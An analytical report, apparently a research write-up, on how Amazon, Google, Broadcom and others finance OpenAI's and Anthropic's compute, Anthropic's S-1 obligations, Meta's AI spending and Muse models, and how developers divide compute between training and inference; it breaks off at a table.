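In February, Microsoft still had rights that limited what AWS could sell. Only Azure was allowed to host "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models, in which a program sends one request, gets an answer and leaves no record for the next request. Amazon and OpenAI planned a "stateful" service, which keeps track of earlier work so that an agent can continue a long task. Microsoft maintained that any stateless calls resulting from OpenAI's work with Amazon would still have to run on Azure. This left plenty of room for dispute, because a stateful agent also sends the model many requests.

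Microsoft considered suing over the Amazon deal, according to a Financial Times report that 张 summarizes in Chinese in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. In April, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract instead. The new terms ended Microsoft's near-exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud services and let AWS formally supply them. Amazon agreed to pay the rest of its investment only after this change.

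Amazon paid OpenAI the last of the $50 billion in the final week of July. The reported triggers for the $35 billion were an OpenAI stock market listing or a major AI breakthrough, and neither had happened. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) also reports that Amazon has paid in full and owns about 5% of OpenAI.

Amazon therefore gave up conditions that would have protected it if OpenAI fell short. The timing suggests that it cared more about being able to sell OpenAI's services and having a customer that could afford to fill its data centers.

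### Amazon's investments in Anthropic

Amazon had committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic by mid-2026 and paid $18 billion of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) breaks down the $18 billion using Amazon's quarterly filing. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. It then bought preferred stock twice in the second quarter of 2026, for $5 billion each time.

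Amazon will provide the remaining $15 billion in installments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under its AWS contracts, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the financing agreement but blacked out the amounts of capacity. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many chips each installment requires.

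In return, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS between May 2026 and April 2036. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts the capacity at up to 5 GW of Trainium over ten years. The minimum payment probably covers much less. It averages $11 billion a year, which would pay for about 1.8 GW at the annual rate of $6.25 billion per gigawatt implied by OpenAI's contract. At that rate, 5 GW would cost about $31 billion a year.

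Amazon also pays Anthropic in the ordinary course of business, because AWS sells access to the Claude models to its own customers. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon can use these payments to collect part of its loans to Anthropic. It still holds $6.2 billion of notes that it could not convert into shares without exceeding a 12% cap on its stake. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to subtract the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

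Amazon's investment in Anthropic has so far been worth far more to Amazon than Anthropic's cloud contract. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, about $220 billion more than it had paid. That gain is twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with AWS over ten years. Most of the gain is unrealized, and it depends on investors continuing to value Anthropic highly.

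### From Amazon's investment to its cloud revenue

A dollar that Amazon invests in OpenAI can return to Amazon as revenue:

1. Amazon pays OpenAI a dollar for new shares. It records the shares as an asset, so the payment does not reduce its profit.
2. OpenAI uses the dollar to pay its AWS bill. AWS counts it as revenue, like a dollar from any other customer.
3. AWS provides the computing, which costs it electricity, staff time and part of the useful life of chips bought with its capital budget.

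Amazon then has its dollar back and owns the shares, which are in effect an unusual form of payment for computing. Amazon has made a normal sale if the shares keep their value, but if they become worthless, it has given the computing away, even though it reported a dollar of revenue at the time.

No one can trace whether OpenAI pays AWS with Amazon's money, but the size of the contracts limits how much of the bill Amazon could be funding. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI equals 36% of OpenAI's $138 billion commitment to AWS. Its maximum investment in Anthropic, $33 billion, equals 30% of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment, although Anthropic received $8 billion of that investment before the current contract began.

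These shares are effectively larger in the early years, because OpenAI received the whole $50 billion within about five months but will pay AWS over eight years. At $17 billion a year, Amazon's money alone could cover OpenAI's AWS bill for almost three years, after which OpenAI would need other funding.

### Whether circular financing inflates demand

Critics call such arrangements circular financing and argue that they make demand for AI look stronger than it is. As its order book grows, a cloud company borrows or spends to build more data centers, but some of the orders exist only because it gave the customer the money. Telecom equipment makers had this problem around 2000. They lent customers money to buy equipment from them, and when many of those customers failed, the manufacturers lost both the loans and future sales.

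AWS depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic for its future orders. At the end of September, it had a backlog of $578 billion in work that customers had contracted for but AWS had not yet delivered. The two developers could account for as much as 43% of that backlog, if it includes their contracts at full value.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also account for much of AWS's recent growth. Amazon reported that AWS sales rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the third quarter, which works out to an increase of about $13 billion. If the two companies' payments were spread evenly over their contracts, they would come to about $7 billion a quarter, or just over half of the increase. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic was already a large AWS customer a year earlier and Amazon has yet to deliver much of the new capacity.

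On the October earnings call, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers took up the capacity almost immediately, according to 鲍. At that rate, Amazon installs about 560,000 accelerators a quarter, roughly as many as it built into Project Rainier. In July, Jassy told investors that Amazon could not meet all of 2026's demand even with $220 billion of capital spending (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

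The chips are in use, which answers the charge that the orders are fictitious. Whose money paid for them makes little difference to the supply of compute. Their use is weaker evidence that demand will last, because a developer that trains models with investors' money also keeps its chips busy. The better test is whether the developers' customers pay them enough to cover their cloud bills.

For now, Anthropic's revenue covers its compute costs. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion and revenue was $17.0 billion, leaving about $7 billion for everything else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the customers, but about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use.

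The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI, which 张 says is still losing money. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the $110 billion funding round would cover more than two years at that rate. Until OpenAI's customers pay for more of its compute, part of the demand that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are building for depends on investors' money.

### Suppliers that lend to Anthropic

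Broadcom's financing of Anthropic is more plainly circular than Amazon's, because the money can be used only to pay Broadcom. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chip equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom has agreed to accept notes (promises to pay later) for up to $42 billion of that rent. Rijo quotes the rule that no amount drawn on a note may "be paid in cash".

The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter and pays no cash until later. If it paid $1 billion of rent with 9% notes, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years. The notes would be expensive for a company with plenty of cash, but they let Anthropic use the chips now and pay for them from later revenue.

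Google has bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030. Google can withhold part of the additional money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, though Anthropic says it has always exceeded them so far. The targets make it less likely that Google is financing a customer that lacks demand for its own products.

Outside lenders also pay for some of the chips. Forkast reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $71 billion of debt for special-purpose vehicles, companies set up only to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover part of the loss on about $30 billion of the debt if the chips are worth less than expected. Broadcom would therefore still lose money if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were hard to rent to anyone else.

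Smaller suppliers are the most financially exposed to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue. The contracts equal 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Alphabet, but 39% for both Broadcom and the internet infrastructure company Akamai, and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young data center company, the contract is worth about 23 times its revenue.

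### Anthropic's obligations to 2045

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and related infrastructure, in the November 10 version of its Form S-1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A US company files this form before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

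The pressure is greatest from October 2027 to December 2030. Subtracting the first year leaves about $381 billion for that period, or $117 billion a year. After 2030 the average drops to about $30 billion a year, though Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts by then.

In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue. To pay $117 billion a year at that ratio, the company would need about $200 billion of annual revenue, three times its third-quarter rate. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, so tripling in a year or two would be a sharp slowdown. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and it must pay much of the $117 billion a year even if growth stops.

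Anthropic's strictest contracts are with the three large cloud companies. The table below lists the main commitments that Anthropic or its suppliers have disclosed. It draws on Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and other accounts.

| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | at least 121.3 | April 2026 – July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
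| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 – April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 – June 2033 | after a breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2026 – 2029 | 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Partners in Anthropic's own data center program | 125.2 | five-year leases | not disclosed |
| Nscale | about 45 | six years | not disclosed |
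| Akamai | about 11.6 | seven years | not disclosed |

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. The suppliers still have to deliver the capacity, and Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel any block that has not arrived. This matters because Microsoft itself has been waiting for rented GPUs.

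The $125.2 billion covers Anthropic Direct, a program that gives the company more control over its data centers. Partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the company wants this because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute while competing with it. They could put their own AI products first when chips are short, and they may also learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders.

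Anthropic can pay its bills for the next year. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit, about twice what falls due within the year. Its stock market listing in November added more. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, or $56–63 billion in total, and the final offering was larger.

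The longer-term risk comes from Anthropic owing far more for compute than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and it now owes more than 80 times that amount for compute.

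Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much it can sell. It could lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much. Amodei said Anthropic plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, meaning that it expects to do better nine times out of ten. That is cautious if the forecasts are sound, but Anthropic has little history to base them on because its revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year.

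### Why earlier reports gave lower totals

Anthropic left the total blank when it first published its S-1 on October 26, so journalists added up the individual contracts it described. Forlini added $125–150 billion for future TPU capacity to $417 billion of commitments, for a total of $542–567 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. Kahn's higher figure matches the sum of the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion of Anthropic Direct leases and the $150 billion at the top of the TPU estimate.

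A week later, Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This total included contracts signed after September 30. The commitment to Google's cloud had also risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The November 10 version added another $5.5 billion.

Most of the gap between the October and November totals must come from contracts that Anthropic did not describe individually. The commitments in the table above add up to about $580 billion, less than two thirds of the $900.9 billion. The S-1 does not name every supplier. Cape Fear Advisors found the Akamai contract in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

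Anthropic may plan to spend more than $900.9 billion. Its table of obligations excludes the additional TPU capacity for 2028–2031 because the price depends on how much its suppliers deliver and where. If the $900.9 billion total also excludes that capacity, Anthropic's planned spending exceeds $1 trillion.

But adding everything together also mixes firm commitments with contracts that Anthropic can cancel. The best-documented firm amount is the $276.2 billion in minimum cloud payments. Anthropic could end the SpaceX rental, however, after paying only a fraction of the $120.5 billion.

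### The SpaceX rental

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic.

Further agreements through October raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity, which uses Nvidia chips, in December 2026. Anthropic will then pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That annual amount is more than twice what OpenAI paid all its cloud suppliers in 2025.

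Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would pay SpaceX at most about $22 billion from December onward. SpaceX could also take the chips back for its own models by the middle of 2027, so Anthropic cannot rely on them for a training run planned for late that year.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its total compute bill, on compute under short-term commitments. It said this cost much more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Three months at the original SpaceX fee comes to $3.75 billion, so most of the $5.0 billion probably went to SpaceX.

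Anthropic named this spending as a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic paid for all its compute in the third quarter. Anthropic would have little reason to accept that price if Amazon or Google could supply the same capacity now.

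### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI has larger contracts with Microsoft and Oracle than with Amazon. In October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. CoreWeave said its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion.

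Together with Amazon's $138 billion, these contracts bring OpenAI's total to about $710 billion. This total is not comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion because it comes from announcements and press reports, which give the full value of each contract but little detail on what OpenAI would owe if it used less. The Microsoft figure also predates the April renegotiation.

A few years ago, OpenAI relied almost entirely on Microsoft. It now uses several large suppliers, so it can get capacity from whichever company finishes its data centers first, and a delay at one site matters less. But it also has to make its models work on more kinds of chips, including Trainium.

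### Contracted capacity and capacity running in 2026

Much of the capacity in these contracts does not exist yet. The table below compares the contracted amounts with what the developers can use in 2026.

| Deal | Contracted | Available in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Amazon | about 2 GW of Trainium | undisclosed; Trainium4 arrives from 2027 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | up to 5 GW of Trainium over ten years | Project Rainier and an undisclosed amount of newer capacity |
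| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | about 3.5 GW of TPUs | none; delivery runs from 2027 to 2031 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | contract period began in November |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | all of it by December, if SpaceX is on time |
| Anthropic and Nscale | about 460 MW | none; the campus is still at the planning stage |

Amazon, Google and Nscale could together supply Anthropic with about 9 GW, more than six times the 1.4 GW it reportedly had at the end of 2025. Most of this will arrive in 2027 or later, and the 5 GW from Amazon is a maximum. The SpaceX rental probably adds more to the compute Anthropic can use at the end of 2026 than any other new deal, although it is small compared with all the contracts combined.

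The Nscale contract also suggests what future capacity will cost. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions* puts the contract's value at roughly $45 billion over six years for the first building at a West Virginia campus. That is about $16 billion per gigawatt per year, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of owning and running a Blackwell site. Newer chips probably explain part of the difference, and Nscale has to cover its borrowing costs and make a profit.

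None of the companies has published how much of any contract is for training. OpenAI and Amazon said that the 2 GW of Trainium would support the stateful service, Frontier (a platform for managing AI agents), and "other advanced workloads". The two named products run finished models for customers, so they mainly need inference. The other workloads could include training, and Amazon designed Trainium for both training and inference.

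Anthropic's contracts are no easier to divide between training and serving customers. The company trains on Amazon's chips at Project Rainier, but it has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across its cloud suppliers. A new contract can therefore free up capacity for training even if Anthropic uses the new chips only to serve customers. If it moves Claude's users to SpaceX's GPUs, for example, it can train its next model on more of Amazon's Trainium chips.

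## Meta's spending and its models

At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic. In November 2026, its Muse Wonder model scored 44 on an index of AI capability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's 2026 budget of $135–145 billion is large enough to rule out a lack of money as the cause of this gap. More likely causes are a late start and the time a new team needs to learn how to train such models, though the lab also has to share chips with Meta's advertising business.

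### How the spending has to pay

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent out chips they do not need. Meta has no established cloud business, so it must earn back its spending through advertising, its own AI products or new lines of revenue. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, reported in the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that advertising brought in $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion in revenue, or almost 98%. All other revenue was about $1.4 billion, while capital spending that quarter was $31.1 billion.

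Meta says AI already makes its advertising more effective. Li credited new models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions, which are purchases and other actions that advertisers want. Revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, to $64.6 billion. AI probably explains only part of that growth, because Meta also shows more ads each year, and Li said a better economy and exchange rates helped raise ad prices in the second quarter.

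Meta's operating income fell 37% in the third quarter, to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). The main cause was a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement with 48 US states over teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026). Without the charge, operating income would have risen about 11%, but costs would still have grown 36%, faster than revenue. Much of the AI spending has yet to reduce profit through depreciation.

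The strain is clearer in Meta's free cash flow, which was only $784 million in the second quarter and negative in the third. By late October, the company had started to sell $35 billion of new shares and planned a further $60 billion program, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).

Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July that Meta also expected to earn money from subscriptions, AI agents that serve businesses' customers, and an API, which lets other companies' software use Meta's models. It might sell compute directly too. He said that Meta had received many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it", but that it expected higher margins from selling the output of its models.

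Those offers limit Meta's risk while chips are scarce, but they protect it less over the long term, because Meta would most want to sell compute if demand for AI fell short of expectations, and other companies would then have spare chips too.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta began releasing its earlier language models, the Llama series, in 2023. It let outside developers download and adapt them, which made Llama popular with companies that wanted to run their own models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 came close to the best closed models in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025.

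Zuckerberg reorganized the company's AI work that summer. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left later that year.

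In October 2025, Zuckerberg said he wanted to make Meta "the leading frontier AI lab", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. He defended the planned increase in spending, saying, "We want to make sure we’re not underinvesting". Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that Meta's shares plunged.

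Zuckerberg wants to build what he calls personal superintelligence. Billions of people would each have an agent that knows their goals and works on them around the clock. He said in July that coding agents came first because programmers will put up with a difficult setup and because software is easier to train on. A consumer agent has to work without any setup.

Meta released the first of its new models, Muse Spark, in spring 2026 and updated it three times by September. In August it launched the agent, also called Muse. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, followed on October 12, and a small one, Muse Ember, on November 9.

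Unlike Llama, the Wonder models are proprietary. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Meta charges $4 per million input tokens for Muse Wonder and offers Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code. Customers' payments can therefore help cover training costs, which was harder with Llama because anyone could download it.

### How the Muse models compare

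The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. The table below uses the version it introduced on October 27. The costs are what a customer pays for an average task in the index, with the model set to reason at length.

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | – |
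| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | – |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 37 | – |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |

The scores for Muse Wonder and Muse Ember come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The score for Muse Spark 1.3 is Meta's own figure, as reported in TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026).

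Muse Wonder is expensive for its score. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher and costs less than a fifth as much per task.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 and ranked third overall on September 2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Artificial Analysis made the index harder two days later and again in October. These changes account for most or all of the fall to 37.

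The October revision also changed the ranking. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 at its launch, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. On the new version, Anthropic and OpenAI models hold the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon is sixth with 50, so Muse Wonder Full must have scored 50 or less. It leads on one of the nine tests, the one that requires answers from long documents.

Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the index on private test sets or hidden answers, so developers have less chance to tune their models to the questions. Models that owed part of their old score to such tuning would fall. But the revision also replaced several tests, and Meta's models may simply be weaker at the new ones.

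Muse Ember compares much better with its competitors. It matches Claude Haiku 5.5's score at about a third of the cost, and no cheaper model scores as high. Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task, seven times as much as Muse Ember.

Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. It answered 21.1% of the questions on a test of facts correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. It therefore gives fewer false answers than Haiku. In coding, Ember beats Haiku on tasks in a computer terminal but trails it on changes that a software project's maintainer would accept.

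### Advertising and the AI lab share the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had about 55% of the company's running compute at the end of 2025, with the rest going to recommender systems and other core business. Outside estimates put the split at roughly even in mid-2025, before Zuckerberg gave the new lab priority. The lab's share has probably grown further since.

Meta still has a strong reason to use its chips for advertising. If better recommendations raised ad revenue by 1%, Meta would earn about $2.4 billion more a year. Epoch AI puts the cost of owning and running a gigawatt of Blackwell chips at $8.5 billion a year, so the extra revenue would pay for about 0.28 GW, or 300,000 H100e. Any project that achieved the 1% gain with fewer chips would cover its computing cost, and Meta could measure the added revenue within weeks, while a new frontier model may earn nothing for a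 year or more.

The two uses are also becoming harder to separate. Meta's older ad system scores every possible ad separately for each person. Its new Generative Recommender uses a language model to evaluate the ads and the person's preferences together and predict the best match. Language models also process every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels to identify its topic and tone, and Meta has begun to use Muse models for similar work. A better Muse model could therefore raise ad revenue even if few outside customers bought it.

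### Rented capacity and the joint ventures

Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. The deals added little to its compute in 2025, but Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more AI compute than it owns as the capacity arrives. Li said rented cloud capacity was one reason Meta's infrastructure costs grew in the second quarter of 2026.

An analyst asked Zuckerberg in July why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while it considered offers for its own. He answered that demand for compute far exceeded supply, and that it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's capacity for a short-term profit when the company could use it to build more valuable products. Renting also suits Meta's priorities, since Li said the company valued near-term capacity more than long-term capacity.

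Meta owns 20% of the joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas, which will add capacity after 2027. Its share of the expected $41 billion cost is about $8 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start renting the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. The Texas site, in El Paso, is a joint venture with the investment company BlackRock and is planned to reach 1 GW.

The $41 billion probably pays mainly for buildings, power equipment and cooling. A single gigawatt site with all its computers costs $35 billion or more, so the money would not cover two sites of this size and their chips. Meta would have to buy or rent the chips separately.

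This arrangement spreads Meta's costs over time without removing them. If the partners wanted to recover their $33 billion share over 15 years with a 7% return, for example, Meta would owe them about $3.6 billion a year in rent, roughly 2% of its expected expenses for 2026.

In return, Meta can wait to choose its servers, which is its largest decision. Li said the company was laying foundations for 2028 and beyond that would let it make that choice later, based on the pace of AI adoption. If demand is weak, Meta can buy fewer chips, but it would probably still owe rent on the buildings.

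### Why similar compute has not produced similar models

Meta's capital spending makes its AI lab look much better supplied with compute than it is. The company's $72.2 billion of capex in 2025 was more than ten times what Anthropic reportedly paid for cloud computing, but capex buys assets that last for years, and many of Meta's chips serve advertising. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs had 84% as much compute as Anthropic, 63% as much as Google DeepMind and 57% as much as OpenAI.

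Meta's shortfall against OpenAI could explain part of the difference in results, but its 16% shortfall against Anthropic explains very little of a 21-point gap. These estimates are uncertain, and they predate most of the work on the models released in autumn 2026. Anthropic has since increased its compute spending to nearly $10 billion a quarter, so its advantage may have been much larger when it trained Fable 5.2.

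Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores two points higher than Muse Wonder, a result that is harder to explain by compute. All Chinese companies together had about 1 million H100e from official purchases at the end of 2025, roughly as much as Meta's lab alone. Smuggled chips and rentals abroad would raise that total, but Moonshot shares it with many other companies.

Comparisons between Meta's own models are more favorable to scale. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) compares Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full on tasks Meta had focused on late in training and on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the second group than the trend for Muse Spark would predict from its score on the first. Meta attributes this to a larger and stronger base model, which is the model after pretraining and before any later training.

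This is good evidence that a larger pretraining run helped, since the same company trained both models. But Meta chose the tasks and probably improved its data and methods between the two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. A developer can also improve steadily by scaling up and still trail competitors that use their compute better.

The most convincing explanation for the remaining gap is that Meta has had less time. It began what it calls a "ground-up overhaul" in August 2025. Fourteen months later it released Muse Wonder, which it had trained at its new gigawatt-scale Prometheus data center and which Zuckerberg called Meta's first frontier model. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had spent years on the trial runs that show which data and training methods work at large scale, and Meta cannot get those results by building a bigger cluster.

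Meta could hire researchers more quickly. In October 2025, Zuckerberg claimed that the lab already had the industry's highest talent density (*Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call*, 2025). If he was right, a year with excellent researchers and about a million H100e was not enough to catch up. New hires also need shared tools and experience working together before they can run a large training program well.

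Meta's data may suit its advertising business better than its models. Billions of people's posts show what those people like, but include few examples of how to fix a large software project or solve a research problem in physics. AI companies with popular coding agents can learn from how programmers use them. Meta has itself been a customer of such companies, and Li listed payments for other companies' AI tokens among the causes of Meta's rising expenses.

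If the late start is the main cause, Meta should close the gap as it trains more models. There is little sign of that yet. Muse Wonder scores 7 points higher than Muse Spark 1.3, but the index's top score also rose by 7 points between late October and November.

### The cost of running Muse

Meta told investors in October that the Muse agent was "very compute-intensive to run". It expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make the agent profitable once its revenue sources had grown. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call, attributes the plan to Zuckerberg.

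The prices of Meta's models suggest that the goal is realistic. Muse Ember scores one point lower than Muse Spark 1.3, but its input tokens cost one twelfth as much and its output tokens less than one eighth. Meta trained Ember with the help of Muse Wonder Full, so some of the compute that went into its largest model also improved its cheapest one. But prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because Meta may charge little for Ember to attract customers.

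Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes Ember as suited to the steps that agents repeat all day, such as calling other programs and extracting information from documents. Muse could use Ember for this routine work and Muse Wonder, which Meta plans to offer to Muse's subscribers first, only for difficult tasks. At the costs per task in the index, Ember would have to handle about 92% of tasks to cut the average cost to a tenth of Muse Wonder's.

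Even a tenfold gain in efficiency would not necessarily free any chips for training. If Muse grew from 10 million accounts to 100 million and each person used it as much as now, the agent would need the same compute as before. A hundred million users would still be less than 3% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

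## How developers divide compute, and how large a training run it allows

A run that used one million H100e for 100 days could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 150 times the usual estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025. But developers use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers. In 2024, the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for only about 7% of its compute spending.

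### Experiments, final runs and customers

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI divides this into $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion for inference, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, R&D came to $6 billion.

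Only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Before the year ended, Epoch AI reported that the company expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, which would leave about $7 billion of its $16.3 billion cloud bill for inference. On these figures, inference spending roughly quadrupled from 2024, while R&D spending less than doubled.

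Anthropic appears to have moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts inference at 40% of the total. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

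The change may be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion from Anthropic's reported gross margin, assuming that inference was the only cost of serving customers. If serving them involved other costs, inference took less than 40% in 2025.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

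| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
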